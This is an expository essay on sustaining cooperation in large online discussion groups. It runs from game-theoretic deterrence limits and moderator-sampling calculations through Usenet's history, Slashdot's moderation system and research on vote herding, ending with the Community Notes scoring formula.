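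With 1,000 members who each slip 1% of the time, a normal round has about ten lapses. If the group stops cooperating whenever there are more than ten, it will stop in 42% of rounds even though nobody has defected on purpose. If it tolerates 20, it will stop by accident only about once in 670 rounds. But then a deliberate defection will change the result only if exactly 20 others slip, which has about a 0.18% chance of happening.

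A penalty deters defection only if its size, multiplied by the chance that one defection triggers it, is at least as large as the gain from defecting. Accidents can also trigger the penalty, and the group's average loss from them cannot exceed the value of cooperation. The chance that one defection triggers the penalty must therefore be fairly high compared with the chance that accidents do.

If the threshold is close to the normal number of lapses, a large group fails about half the time, and the chance that one member's behavior decides the outcome shrinks like 1/√N. A more lenient threshold raises that chance relative to the chance of failure, but makes both exponentially small, so only an exponentially large penalty would deter anyone. The worst possible penalty is the loss of all future cooperation, which is proportional to 1/(1 − δ), so 1/(1 − δ) has to grow almost exponentially with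 N, as Sugaya and Wolitzky proved. Better information does not help, because even a group that saw every outcome perfectly would use that information only to decide whether to give up.

They point out that large groups that cooperate successfully do not seem to rely on such threats. The Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers organises more than 7,000 producers, who make over 90% of Canada's maple syrup, and monitors each member's sales. If a producer breaks the rules, the federation can have her premises searched and her syrup impounded, and she may face fines and eventually lose her farm. Fear of a price war does not appear to be why these producers comply. However, the federation has the government's backing, so it shows how a strong enforcer works rather than what producers could achieve alone.

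### Members who never cooperate

Even perfect information about individuals may not be enough to sustain cooperation. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) show in *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games* that people who always defect can destroy cooperation in a large group whose members know one another's identity, as they do among anonymous strangers. If these defectors do better than the average member, everyone will want to imitate them. Cooperation therefore depends on being able to make defectors worse off than the average member.

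Withdrawing effort does not work, because it hurts everybody. Paying contributors does not work either if the members have to fund the payments themselves, since anyone who neither contributes nor pays is still better off than the average. Compulsory fines on non-contributors make cooperation possible again, as does a reliable outsider with enough money to pay each member who contributes. A ban is like a fine in that it takes the benefits of the discussion away from one person and leaves them to the rest.

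The same analysis shows when ignoring a defector is enough to sustain cooperation. Suppose helping somebody costs 1 and is worth 3 to the person helped and X to every onlooker. In a large group, patient members who see everything can sustain cooperation by refusing to help people who always defect if X is below 1, which is half the difference between the benefit to the person helped and the cost. If X is above 1, cooperation fails however well they monitor each other. A forum can therefore punish someone by ignoring her questions if its answers are mostly useful to the person who asked. If onlookers learn almost as much, she can still benefit from the answers other people get.

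### A moderator with fifty checks

The following illustration applies these ideas to a forum moderator. The calculations are not results from either paper.

In each round, a moderator picks K of the N members at random, looks at what they did and bans anyone who defected. Let v be what membership is worth to a member in each round, compared with being banned. A ban costs her v in every later round, which is worth δv/(1 − δ) in total. The chance that the moderator checks her is K/N, so she complies if

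gain ≤ (K/N)·δv/(1 − δ)

This is the earlier deterrence condition, with K/N as the chance of detection and the value of future membership as the penalty. With K = 50 and δ = 0.99, the right-hand side is 4.95v for 1,000 members and 0.05v for 100,000. The largest gain the moderator can deter is therefore a hundredth as large in the bigger group. To deter the same gain in both, she would have to check 5,000 members a round in the bigger one.

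In the example with mN = 3, a member gets 3 in each round if everyone contributes and keeps 1 unit of effort if she is banned, so v is 2. She gains almost 1 by withholding care. Fifty checks are then enough for a group of up to about 9,900 members.

Deterrence can fail earlier, because v depends on how the other members behave. With 8,000 members, fifty checks deter a gain of 1.24 as long as everyone else complies. If more than about 13% of them stop contributing, membership loses so much value that the threat of a ban no longer deters anyone. The forum then has over 1,000 defectors, and the moderator finds only six or seven of them in each round. A temporary wave of bad behaviour could therefore do lasting damage to a forum that seemed to have more than enough moderation.

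Pai and colleagues mention that checking K players out of N satisfies their condition with ε = 0 and γ = K/N. Therefore, no scheme based on such checks can deter a defection that gains more than δ/(1 − δ)·(K/N) times the range of payoffs. The moderator reaches that limit if a ban takes away the entire range, so no other use of the same fifty checks would work better.

The table compares her with a group that relies on a general breakdown. It gives the number of rounds, 1/(1 − δ), that a member must expect to stay for the threat to deter a gain equal to v. The middle column assumes that each member slips 1% of the time and that the group counts every lapse and chooses the best threshold.

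| Members | General breakdown | Fifty random checks and bans |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 3 |
| 1,000 | about 3,850 | 21 |
| 10,000 | about 2 × 10²⁰ | 201 |
| 100,000 | more than 10¹⁷⁰ | 2,001 |

In the group of 100,000, the moderator checks one member in 2,000, while the breakdown scheme requires an exact count of everyone's lapses. Her task is still hard because few people expect to stay on a forum for 2,001 rounds, but the breakdown scheme could not work for any human group of that size.

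### Signed comments and scarce attention

Neither paper is about forums, and the closest example is the remark about ratings on eBay and Airbnb. The impossibility results seem at first not to apply to forums, because every comment has a name attached and anyone can read it. The raw information therefore grows with the number of members, much as it does with individual ratings.

But a comment can lead to a punishment only after somebody has read it and judged it. Attention and judgement are scarce, so the relevant C for a forum is the information in the judgements people make, not in the text they could have read. Some norms take more judgement to enforce than others. Anyone can see an insult, but finding out whether a commenter read the article or checked a claim may take longer than writing the comment did.

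Reports raise C by directing the moderator to comments that are likely to break a norm. Suppose that 100,000 members each post one comment a round and 1,000 of these comments break a norm. A moderator who checks fifty comments at random each round would find one violation every two rounds on average. If she instead reads fifty reported comments and half of the reports are justified, she finds 25. The chance of catching a given violation rises from 0.05% to 2.5%, and the largest gain she can deter rises from 0.05v to about 2.5v. She needs only fifty reports a round, so monitoring can work even if most of the 100,000 members don't report violations (second-order free-riding).

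Reports work less well when many people break the norm. If 50,000 comments break it and every report is justified, the chance of catching any one of those comments is 0.1%. This is another reason a moderator who can preserve good behaviour may be unable to restore it.

A filter is a program that judges every comment automatically, usually less accurately than a person would. Even a poor filter can supply a lot of information. If it judges each comment correctly only 60% of the time, its capacity is about 0.03 bits per comment, or 2,900 bits for 100,000 comments, compared with at most 50 bits for the moderator's checks. A single flag would be far too little evidence for a ban, since the filter would flag 40% of good comments. But over 100 comments, a careful member would collect about 40 flags and a careless one about 60, and chance would usually change either total by only about five.

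A longer record makes mistakes rarer. With a cut-off halfway between the two rates, a forum of 1,000 members needs records of about 230 comments to expect no more than one wrongful ban, while a forum of 100,000 needs about 440. The required length grows slowly with the size of the forum, like the log N factor in the theorem on audits. However, the filter can only help with norms whose violation leaves some trace in the text, and it deters a single violation much less than habitual ones.

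The assumption that members make mistakes independently also fits forums imperfectly, because one insult often provokes others. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that if mistakes are independent only between separate clusters of people, their limit holds with C multiplied by the size of a cluster, which makes it less restrictive. If everybody's mistakes are connected, the limit no longer depends on N. They predict that targeted sanctions work much better than collective ones in large groups, even when information is scarce, but this prediction is untested. They do cite a 2013 experiment by Gabriele Camera, Marco Casari and Maria Bigoni, which included public monitoring and found less cooperation in larger groups.

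A forum can also reduce N by splitting into smaller forums. If one moderator spreads fifty checks over 100 forums of 1,000 members each, every member's chance of being checked is the same as before. Splitting helps if each new forum has its own moderator making fifty checks, but that takes 5,000 checks in total. Members may also lose less when they are banned from one small forum than from the whole site, which would lower v. Much smaller groups might manage without a moderator, since the threat of a general breakdown described in the table can work among 100 people who expect to stay for 11 rounds, provided they trust one another to cooperate in the first place.

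## Usenet: discussion at scale without a central authority

Usenet, a discussion system older than the Web, put thousands of small forums called newsgroups on a single worldwide network. Each newsgroup had its own topic, and most had no moderator. Three graduate students started Usenet in 1979 by linking computers at Duke University and the University of North Carolina, according to *UseNet and Democratization* (2026), a course handout by the computer scientist Bryan Ford. Each computer, or server, periodically dialled its neighbours to exchange new messages, so each message spread from server to server until it reached them all. A new server could join as soon as one existing server agreed to exchange messages with it. By 1987 Usenet linked about 5,000 sites and carried about 1,000 messages a day, according to American Heritage's *And Then There Was Usenet*.

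Nobody owned Usenet. In 1987 the administrators of its busiest sites, half-jokingly known as the Backbone Cabal, reorganised the newsgroups and introduced a voting procedure for new ones. When the Cabal refused to accept groups about sex and drugs, two users created a separate family of newsgroups, with names beginning with "alt", where anyone could add a group without a vote. Enough sites carried these groups that the Cabal could not stop them. A few newsgroups had a moderator who approved each post before it appeared, but in most, anybody could post anything.

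### Attention as a common-pool resource

In *Managing the Virtual Commons* (1994), the sociologists Peter Kollock and Marc Smith analysed Usenet as a problem of cooperation. They described a network of about 4,500 newsgroups with roughly two million participants. They considered the main shared resource to be bandwidth, meaning both the network's capacity to carry messages and the participants' capacity to pay attention to them.

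A newsgroup depends on both a public good and a common-pool resource. Useful answers are a public good because reading one doesn't use it up, but people may supply too few of them. Attention is a common-pool resource, like a fishery. Everyone who posts takes some of the time people have for reading, which leaves less for others, so the danger is that people take too much.

Suppose a reader has half an hour a day for a newsgroup and spends a minute on each post. She has time to spare if the group gets 20 posts a day, but if it gets 60, she misses half, and a pointless post she reads takes the place of one that might have been worth reading. The person who wrote it hardly notices. A worthless post may take a minute to write, but if 10,000 readers each need five seconds to see that it is worthless, it wastes about 14 hours of their time.

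Kollock and Smith list several ways to overuse the pool, such as posting very long articles, quoting a whole message to add one line, and sending the same message to many groups. Members can also free-ride by asking questions but never answering any, straying off topic, or being rude where others are civil.

They doubted that Olson's argument about large groups applied here, because everyone in a newsgroup can see an off-topic post, whether there are ten of them or 10,000. The total harm therefore grows with the audience. This is true as long as people read most of what others post. However, each reader still loses only five seconds, which is hardly worth writing a rebuke over.

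### Ostrom's design principles

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom compared communities that had long managed fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems with others that had failed. She identified seven features that the successful ones shared, and an eighth that matters for complex systems. Kollock and Smith checked Usenet against the first seven features.

| Ostrom's principle | Usenet in early 1994 |
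|---|---|
| The group has clear boundaries | Almost any newsgroup was open to anyone, and only its name told people whether they belonged there |
| Rules suit local conditions | Many groups had a file of frequently asked questions (FAQ) that explained their rules, but some had none and many newcomers did not read it |
| Most members can help change the rules | Members wrote the FAQs themselves |
| Outside authorities respect the group's rules | Governments hardly interfered |
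| Members monitor one another | This was easy, because everyone could see each post and usually the author's address |
| Penalties start small and increase | Members could advise, mock or insult an offender, but could rarely do more |
| Members can settle disputes cheaply | There was no procedure, and disputes ended when people got tired |

Usenet thus did well on rule-making and monitoring but badly on boundaries, penalties and resolving disputes. In the deterrence condition, the chance of detection p was high, but the penalty F was close to zero for anyone who did not mind being insulted. Kollock and Smith applied the principles to Usenet as a whole and did not compare the newsgroups that coped with those that did not, so their analysis is better at explaining why many groups struggled than why others did well.

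Many newsgroups did well. Kollock and Smith mention one about computer games in which several thousand people around the world exchanged strategies and fixes for bugs. The journalist Wendy Grossman writes in *net.wars* (1997) that she could find the previous day's tennis results in rec.sport.tennis every day for four years, often with a report from somebody who had been at the tournament. Ford thinks that Usenet worked for roughly fifteen years, and that anyone who believes ungoverned discussion is impossible has to explain how it did.

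Part of the explanation is that questions about software or tennis scores have answers that other people can check, and one good answer serves every reader. Ford adds that the early population was small and homogeneous, and that regulars recognised one another. Access to early Usenet was also more restricted than its rules suggest. Most people could reach it only through a university or an employer, which had some power over offenders because it could close their accounts. Institutions rarely did this, and Kollock and Smith note that an expelled user could often find another way in.

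### The September that never ended

Universities also supplied most of the newcomers. Each September a new class of students got accounts, broke the norms, and then learned them from the regulars over the next few weeks. In September 1993 America Online (AOL), a commercial service for home users, began testing Usenet access with a small group of subscribers, and in March 1994 it gave access to the rest, about a million people. Newcomers now arrived all year round. The user Dave Fischer called September 1993 "the September that never ended" (quoted in Tedium, 2020), and the period became known as Eternal September.

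A newsgroup whose regulars can correct every newcomer when a large group arrives once a year may fall behind if the same number arrive every month. Suppose a newsgroup has 1,000 regulars, and each can correct one newcomer every five months, for a total of 200 a month. If 600 students arrive in September, the regulars will have corrected them all by the end of November. If 600 people arrive every month, the number left uncorrected grows by 400 a month.

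The group may still catch up, because people who learn the norms can teach them to others. If half of the corrected newcomers become regulars, and 2.5% of regulars leave each month, the number of regulars grows by 7.5% a month. After about 15 months they can correct everyone who arrives, but by then about 3,800 people have joined without being corrected. If the regulars lose patience, and each corrects only one newcomer every ten months while 6% leave each month, their number shrinks by 1% a month and they never catch up. Correcting newcomers is a contribution to a public good, and regulars are likely to do less of it just when the group needs more. Uncorrected newcomers also learn from the posts they see, most of which may be by other uncorrected newcomers.

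Members of the newsgroup alt.best.of.internet reposted the best messages from other groups and allowed no comments or original posts. AOL put the group at the top of a list of suggested newsgroups, and *net.wars* describes the result in its chapter on AOL, *The Making of an Underclass*. AOL subscribers arrived and posted greetings. Old-timers angrily told them to read the FAQ without saying where to find it. Other old-timers joined in until the corrections took up more space than the greetings, and within a couple of months the group was full of arguments.

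Grossman reports that a user named Edward Reid blamed AOL's software. Subscribers paid $3.50 an hour and could not read or write offline, so they had to hurry. The software made it easy to confuse a private reply with a public one, and it had no search function for finding an FAQ. CompuServe, a rival service with nearly twice as many users, saw what had happened and built a connection that caused less trouble. The number of newcomers was therefore only part of the problem, which better preparation could have reduced.

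The regulars also came to judge people by their addresses. In late 1995 a woman posted a blank message to an unfamiliar newsgroup from an ordinary account and received offers of help. A week later she did the same from an AOL address, and some of the same people abused her. This was one informal trial, but the abuse resembles the suspicion newcomers face when people can easily change pseudonyms.

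Fischer later doubted that the old Usenet had been as good as people remembered. In an interview quoted by Boing Boing (2015), he said that his memories of enlightened discussion were mostly "heavy rose-tinting and confirmation bias", and that members of an elitist clique often think their community is open and welcoming.

### The Green Card advertisement

Most of AOL's subscribers meant no harm, and many would have followed the norms if they had known them. Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, two immigration lawyers from Arizona, did not care about the norms. On 12 April 1994 they used a small program to post an advertisement for help with the US Green Card lottery to about 6,000 newsgroups. Tens of thousands of people complained, and their messages knocked the lawyers' internet provider offline. Canter and Siegel said the advertisement had brought them clients, and they wrote a book explaining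 how to advertise the same way.

Ridicule deters people who want a group's respect, so it gave the lawyers, who wanted only attention, little reason to stop. Posting to another newsgroup cost them almost nothing, so the advertisement could be profitable even if hardly anyone in each group answered it. Regulars also could not punish them by refusing to cooperate in future, since the lawyers had never taken part in the discussions.

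### Filters, cancellations and boycotts

Readers could protect themselves with a kill file, a personal list of people whose posts their software would hide. Kill files avoid second-order free-riding, because a reader who adds a name gets the benefit herself. But her filter does nothing for other readers, and the person she has filtered may never find out. Kollock and Smith point out that she still sees other people's replies to the hidden posts. A kill file also blocks only people who have already offended, so it is little use against someone who posts once or keeps changing names.

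Filters can still discourage people who post to get a reaction, if enough readers use them. In 1994 members of the newsgroup alt.tasteless invaded rec.pets.cats with messages about torturing cats. The cat owners eventually learned to filter messages with kill files, but Grossman writes that the invaders gave up after they nearly lost their accounts because of complaints to their system administrators. That threat seems to have mattered at least as much as the loss of an audience.

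Kollock and Smith suggested a community kill file, which would let the members of a newsgroup decide together to ban somebody from posting to it. Usenet had no such thing at the time, and any version would have needed an agreed way to decide who counted as a member.

When Canter and Siegel ran their program again in June 1994, a Norwegian programmer, Arnt Gulbrandsen, wrote a program that deleted their advertisement. Usenet let authors withdraw a post by sending a cancel message, but servers did not check who had sent it, so Gulbrandsen's program could forge cancel messages in the lawyers' name. This worked within hours and spared readers from having to filter out the advertisement themselves. But anyone could forge a cancel message for any post they disliked, and no authority could say which cancellations were legitimate. Ford describes the arms race that followed.

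Each server administrator could also decide what to carry, and a group of them could agree to drop everything from a provider that tolerated abuse. Users called this the Usenet Death Penalty. It put pressure on the one organisation that could close an offender's account, but it was a collective punishment because it silenced all the provider's other customers too. It also required wide agreement among administrators, because news travelled along many overlapping paths and no single server's refusal could cut a site off.

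The most reliable remedy was a moderator. According to a guide that Kollock and Smith quote, moderated groups often grew out of ordinary ones that had become too busy for the average reader or had suffered repeated abuse. A moderator who approves each post can keep unwanted ones from reaching any reader, even if an offender changes names. However, she has to read every submission, and posts wait until she does. Most newsgroups either could not find anyone willing to do this or did not want to give one person so much control.

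### Measurements of overload

In one of the first large quantitative studies of Usenet, Whittaker, Terveen and colleagues (1998) examined 2.15 million messages that about 660,000 people had posted to 500 newsgroups over six months. People posted just over three messages each on average, but a small minority wrote a large proportion of the total. Most messages that tried to open a discussion got no reply, according to AcaWiki's summary of the study, *The dynamics of mass interaction*. Usenet's etiquette discouraged sending a message to several newsgroups at once, but such messages were associated with more interaction. Some of what regulars condemned as waste may therefore have started conversations.

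Replies were distributed as unequally as posts. The communication researcher Itai Himelboim studied 35 political and philosophical newsgroups over six years and found that about 2% of the people who started discussions attracted about half of the replies, according to the University of Georgia's *Network interactions*. A newsgroup with thousands of participants could therefore depend on a few dozen of them.

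Jones, Ravid and Rafaeli (2004), in *Information Overload and the Message Dynamics of Online Interaction Spaces*, tested what happens when a group produces more than its members can read. They expected people to write shorter replies, answer simpler messages and leave. They used 2.65 million messages posted in 1999 and 2000 to the same 500 newsgroups and 100 moderated ones.

Replies averaged 107 new words when a newsgroup was among the busiest quarter of groups and 126 when it was among the quietest quarter. Because a few very long messages can distort a small group's average, Jones and colleagues also ranked 1.5 million individual replies by length. Busier newsgroups still had shorter replies, but this method could not measure the size of the effect. Opening messages that drew a reply averaged 144 new words, compared with 317 for those that did not. If careful posts tend to be long, members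 of a busy group have less reason to write them.

Only 11.5% of the people who posted to a newsgroup in one month had also posted to it the month before, and the proportion was lower in busier groups (a rank correlation of −0.43). Although some who stopped posting may have gone on reading, the prospect of future cooperation can have had little influence on most posters, so the norms must have depended on a small core of regulars. Moderated groups kept more of their posters from month to month, but they were smaller, and new messages in them were less likely to start a discussion. Jones and colleagues accept that their findings have other possible explanations. For example, a popular topic might attract both more messages and more casual visitors, without overload driving anyone away.

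On mailing lists, which send every message to every member, researchers can count the people who leave without ever having posted. Butler (1999), in *The Dynamics of Cyberspace*, followed 206 lists without moderators for four months in 1997. The average list had 168 members, and gained ten and lost seven each month. Larger lists and lists with more messages both gained and lost more members. Lists with more varied topics lost more members but did not gain significantly more. Message traffic accounted for about 23% of the link between a list's size and its gains, and 44% of the link between its size and its losses. These results fit the idea that members like a large audience but tire of reading its messages.

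Butler also reported that larger lists lose a larger share of their members, a finding that Ridings and Wasko (2010) repeat in *Online Discussion Group Sustainability*. This may be partly an artefact of how he handled zeros. His regressions used logarithms, and because zero has no logarithm, he added a millionth to his figures. Suppose a list of ten people and a list of 1,000 both lose members at a rate of 5% a month. The small list will lose nobody in about 60% of months, and each of those months counts as a loss of one in a million. This makes the small list look far more stable than the large one, by about as much as Butler found. His estimates of how much of the effect occurs through message traffic may have the same problem.

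### Decline

Ford thinks spam was the decisive cause of Usenet's decline, though he admits that his own experience may bias his view. He says people left when finding the good posts took more effort than the posts were worth. He thinks competition played at most a minor role, because the Web was still tiny in 1994. He uses the number of books published each year with "UseNet" in the title as a rough measure of interest, and that number peaked in 1995.

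The decline was slower than this suggests. Usenet had over 17,000 newsgroups by the end of 1996, and the groups that Jones and colleagues studied still averaged more than 20 messages a day three years later, about as many as Whittaker and colleagues had found. Some of those messages were probably spam, and counting messages doesn't measure their quality. But by then the Web was no longer tiny, so competition may have mattered more than Ford allows.

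Many users moved first to mailing lists, which had a membership roll and often a moderator, and later to web forums and commercial platforms whose owners could delete posts and ban people. AT&T ended its Usenet service in 2009. Google Groups, which hosted the largest public archive of posts, stopped carrying new ones in February 2024. Usenet still exists on servers such as Eternal September.

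## Slashdot: moderation shared out among readers

Unlike a Usenet kill file, which helped only the reader who kept it, the technology news site Slashdot combined its readers' judgements into scores that everyone could filter by. *Slashdot Moderation* (1999), which the site's founder, Rob Malda, wrote under his screen name, CmdrTaco, explains how the system developed. At first he and the site's other authors deleted annoying comments themselves. When they could no longer keep up, he chose about 25 people who could raise or lower a comment's score, and later added 400 whose own comments the first group had rated highly. Several dozen of the 400 abused the power and immediately lost it. By 1999 the site was getting thousands of comments a day, and Malda had opened moderation to most regular readers. He could not monitor that many people, so he limited what each of them could do.

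### Five points and three days

Every comment has a score between −1 and 5. It normally starts at 1 if the author has logged in and at 0 if the author is anonymous. Every half hour the software gives tokens to some eligible readers, with more tokens when there are more comments. A reader who collects enough tokens becomes a moderator with five points, and uses one point each time she labels a comment. For example, "Informative" raises the comment's score by one and "Flamebait" lowers it by one. The supply of moderation therefore grows with the discussion, unlike a single moderator's reading time.

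Readers set a threshold and see only comments that score at or above it. Slashdot does not delete comments, and anyone who sets the threshold to −1 can read them all. But a troll whose comment drops to −1 loses most of his audience, and therefore most of his reason for posting.

Five points take little time to use, so moderators have less reason to leave the work to others (second-order free-riding), and no single moderator can do much damage with them. Slashdot's *Moderation and Metamoderation* compares the job to jury duty because readers never know when their turn will come. Malda points out in *Designing Community Jury Duty* that almost every moderation system, unlike a court, lets people choose which cases they judge. On Slashdot, people with an agenda cannot volunteer when a story they care about appears. They cannot save points for it either, because unused points expire after three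 days. Moderators cannot mark down the people they are arguing with, since nobody may both rate and comment in the same discussion. A moderator who comments in a discussion she has rated doesn't get her points back. Otherwise she could wait until the discussion was dead, post something, reclaim the points and remain a moderator for as long as she liked.

Karma is a running record of how moderators have rated a member's comments. Members with high karma can start their comments at a score of 2, while those with low karma may start at 0 or −1. Members with negative karma cannot moderate. These rules give people a reason to care about their reputation even if they never meet the same moderator twice. The newest few thousand accounts cannot moderate either, which stops people from registering spare accounts to get moderation points. When picking moderators, the software also skips people who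 read the site obsessively or hardly ever.

Finally, members can rate the ratings, which Slashdot calls meta-moderation. The software shows them randomly chosen ratings, and they mark each one as fair or unfair. Their verdicts affect the moderator's karma, so moderators who rate unfairly are less likely to get points again. This gives moderators a reason to be careful, but a comment they have misjudged keeps its score unless another moderator changes it.

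### Speed, agreement and errors

Lampe and Resnick, in *Slash(dot) and Burn* (2004), analysed two months of records from 2003, during which 24,069 people rated comments. The median moderator gave seven ratings. Paid editors, who had unlimited moderation points, gave only 2.4% of the total. Nearly 8,000 of the moderators posted no comments, so the system drew contributions from people who otherwise only read.

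Most members approved of the results. Meta-moderators agreed with 92% of the ratings they checked, including 94% of positive ratings but only 77% of negative ones. Only 2% of moderators received mostly unfavourable verdicts. This agreement may partly reflect how Slashdot chose its moderators. Members became eligible by writing comments that earlier moderators liked, and stayed eligible by rating comments as meta-moderators would, so people with different tastes were less likely to moderate.

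The ratings were often too slow to help readers. Half of the comments on a typical story appeared within 174 minutes, but more than 40% of the comments that reached a score of 4 took longer than that to get there, so many people had read the discussion before its best comments were marked. Half of the comments that moderators lowered to 0 or −1 got there within 28 minutes, compared with 148 minutes for half of those that rose to 4. One moderator could lower an ordinary comment from 1 to 0, but raising it to 4 took three. Slashdot could have sped this up by giving early ratings more weight, but that would have given early moderators more power and made their mistakes more harmful.

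Unfair ratings often went uncorrected. When at least two-thirds of meta-moderators thought a rating unfair, another moderator reversed it 34% of the time if it was positive and 40% if it was negative. Moderators were least likely to reverse unfair negative ratings on comments that already had low scores, because fewer moderators saw those comments.

Late comments fared worst. Lampe and Resnick divided the comments on each story by when they arrived.

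| | First fifth | Middle | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received a rating | 59% | 25% | 7% |
| Median wait for the first rating | 22 minutes | 79 minutes | 288 minutes |
| Average final score | 1.77 | 1.46 | 1.24 |

Moderators rated 22% of replies, compared with 48% of comments that started a new thread. By default, Slashdot showed readers only replies that scored at least 4. A reply that started at 1 needed three moderators to raise its score before most readers could see it, and moderators who kept the default settings could not see it either. Late comments and replies may also have been worse on average, but they got fewer ratings and lower scores even when Lampe and Resnick allowed for the author's karma, anonymity and the length of the comment. The long waits also suggest a lack of attention, since they were measured only for comments that somebody eventually thought worth rating.

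A later study, *Crowdsourcing civility* (Lampe, Zube and colleagues, 2014), examined whether this kind of moderation could keep political discussion civil. It compared Slashdot's politics section with the rest of the site and found that users moved towards a consensus about which comments deserved a rating and whether it should be up or down. Lampe and colleagues concluded that large discussions can be both lively and civil if members have tools to enforce civility. However, both parts of the site had moderators, so the comparison cannot show how civil either would have been without them.

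### Why too few people rate

Moderators gave about 0.6 ratings per comment in the two months that Lampe and Resnick studied. Slashdot deliberately limited the supply of points so that not every comment could reach 5. But ratings are likely to be scarce even where people can give as many as they like, because a rating is a public good. It helps every later reader but not the person who gives it, who has already read the comment.

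Avery, Resnick and Zeckhauser, in *The Market for Evaluations* (1999), modelled this problem for products that people can try and then report on, such as films. They described messages on electronic bulletin boards as an extreme case. The messages are free, but nobody has time to read them all. Suppose a comment has a 30% chance of being good, and each of 1,000 readers would gain 2 from reading it if it is good and lose 1 if it is bad. Reading it is worth 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1 on average, so nobody will read it first. But if one person read it, at an average loss of 0.1, and reliably reported whether it was good, the other 999 could read it only if it was. They would gain 0.6 each on average, or about 600 in total.

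Making ratings effortless does not solve this, because most of the effort is in reading. Slightly better comments don't help much either. If a comment has a 40% chance of being good, it is worth reading without a rating, for an average gain of 0.2. But a reader who waits for someone else's rating can expect 0.8, so she would still rather not go first.

Avery and colleagues proposed a computerised market in which later readers pay earlier ones for their evaluations. They showed that such a market can produce the right number of evaluations in the right order while meeting any two of these conditions, but not all three: a balanced budget, the same price for everyone who takes the same action, and voluntary participation. They also assumed that people report honestly. Rewarding people for agreeing with others could make them take more care, but it would also discourage unusual opinions and encourage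 collusion. Meta-moderation carries the same risks.

In practice people are more generous than this model predicts. *Auction Markets for Evaluations*, a laboratory study, found that people provided too few evaluations without a market, but the shortfall was much smaller than the theory implied.

Even so, the shortage can be serious. Reddit lets any member vote on anything, but in 2013 the computer scientist Eric Gilbert found that 52% of the popular links he studied there had attracted little notice when first posted. They succeeded only when another user posted them again. In *Over half of all reddit posts go completely ignored*, Olson (2015) pointed out that Gilbert had studied only r/pics, a forum for pictures. Olson then extended the question to the whole site.

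A lack of votes may not be the only reason. Gilbert suggested to Nieman Lab that the later poster might have chosen a better title or time of day, though most of the new titles reused most of the old words. Reddit's general manager, Erik Martin, replied that the site exists for its readers, who lose little if a link succeeds only on the third attempt. That is a fair point about pictures, but a late reply that corrects an error in a discussion is less likely to get another chance, because few people will still be reading and nobody has much reason to post it again.

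### Votes that mislead or backfire

Early ratings can also influence later ones. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested this on a news site similar to Reddit by randomly changing the initial ratings of comments. The experiment lasted five months and covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News. The researchers found that an artificial up-vote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote a comment up and raised its final rating by 25% on average. Because they had chosen the comments at random, the difference could not be due to quality.

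Artificial down-votes had no lasting effect on average. Some readers followed them, but others voted the comment up to correct them. Taylor explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (2013) that artificial up-votes changed how people voted, rather than simply attracting more approving voters.

This suggests that a false up-vote does more lasting harm than a false down-vote. Slashdot may be different, because a comment that loses a point can fall below the threshold at which potential correctors would see it. Slashdot also caps scores at 5, which limits how far herding can raise a popular comment. In the experiment, herding occurred in politics, business and culture but not in information technology, economics or general news. *Culling the herd* (2016), which used randomised experiments on a video-on-demand service, tentatively suggests that ratings resist herding better when people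 have other information about quality. Readers can see a commenter's reasoning, but her facts may be harder to check, so they may rely more on the score when they judge those.

One remedy is to hide scores while people are voting. In 2013 Reddit began letting each community's moderators hide comment scores for a fixed period, as Tausczik and Cupani describe in *How Collaborative Filtering Shapes Discussion on Reddit*. Hiding scores should reduce herding, but it also leaves early readers with less information for deciding what to read.

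Votes also affect the people who receive them. In *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior*, Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec (2014) studied 42 million comments and 140 million votes on four news sites, covering general news, politics, computer games and Korean entertainment. They trained a program to predict a comment's rating from its text. They then paired commenters with similar histories who had just written comments of similar predicted quality, where readers had liked one comment but not the other. They found 35,640 such pairs on CNN's site alone.

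The quality of an author's next three comments fell after a bad reception but did not clearly change after a good one. Authors posted 30% more often than before if readers had voted them down, 20% more often if readers had voted them up, and 15% less often if they got no votes. People who had received down-votes also gave more of them to others in the following week. Cheng and colleagues concluded that ignoring bad comments might work better than punishing them.

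Comparing these pairs was not a randomised experiment, and the program's predictions were only weakly related to how readers actually voted. Two comments that the program scored alike may have differed in sarcasm or in how angry the surrounding argument was, and angry people may post more whether or not anyone votes them down. Cheng and colleagues doubt that quarrels fully explain the changes, because the changes continued in other threads and different people did the voting. They also suggest that disapproval from a trusted authority might work better than disapproval from other users.

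There is some evidence from Slashdot that people can learn from ratings. Lampe and Johnston (2005), in *Follow the (Slash) Dot*, found that newcomers' behaviour depended on the ratings and replies they received, as well as on what they read. A low score on Slashdot also hides the comment and lowers the author's karma. On a site where a down-vote only shows disapproval, it may reward someone who posts to annoy people.

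### Community Notes

A simple count of votes also lets one camp decide what counts as a good comment if most voters belong to it. X, formerly Twitter, tries to prevent this in Community Notes, which it launched in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to the public only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

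The method first appeared in *Birdwatch* (2022). Raters can call a note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0), and the software tries to predict each rating as

rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ·fₙ

μ is a baseline for all ratings and iᵤ is the rater's general leniency. The software uses the pattern of ratings to infer fᵤ and fₙ, the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive when the rater and note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. iₙ measures how helpful the note is after allowing for viewpoint. A note appears only if its iₙ is at least 0.40, its fₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes some further checks.

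Suppose that μ is 0.3 and that raters are equally lenient but belong to two camps, at +1 and −1. One note gets 90 ratings of 1 from the first camp and ten ratings of 0 from the second. The formula fits these ratings exactly if iₙ is 0.2 and fₙ is 0.5, so the note fails even though 90% of raters found it helpful. Another hundred ratings of 1 from the first camp would not change that. A second note, which 80% of each camp finds helpful, has an iₙ of 0.5 and an fₙ of 0, so it passes.

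In practice the second note also needs enough ratings. To avoid showing notes on thin evidence, the software pulls iₙ towards zero when there are few ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that this has the same effect as adding about nine ratings with no support in them, so the second note would need 36 ratings to reach 0.40.

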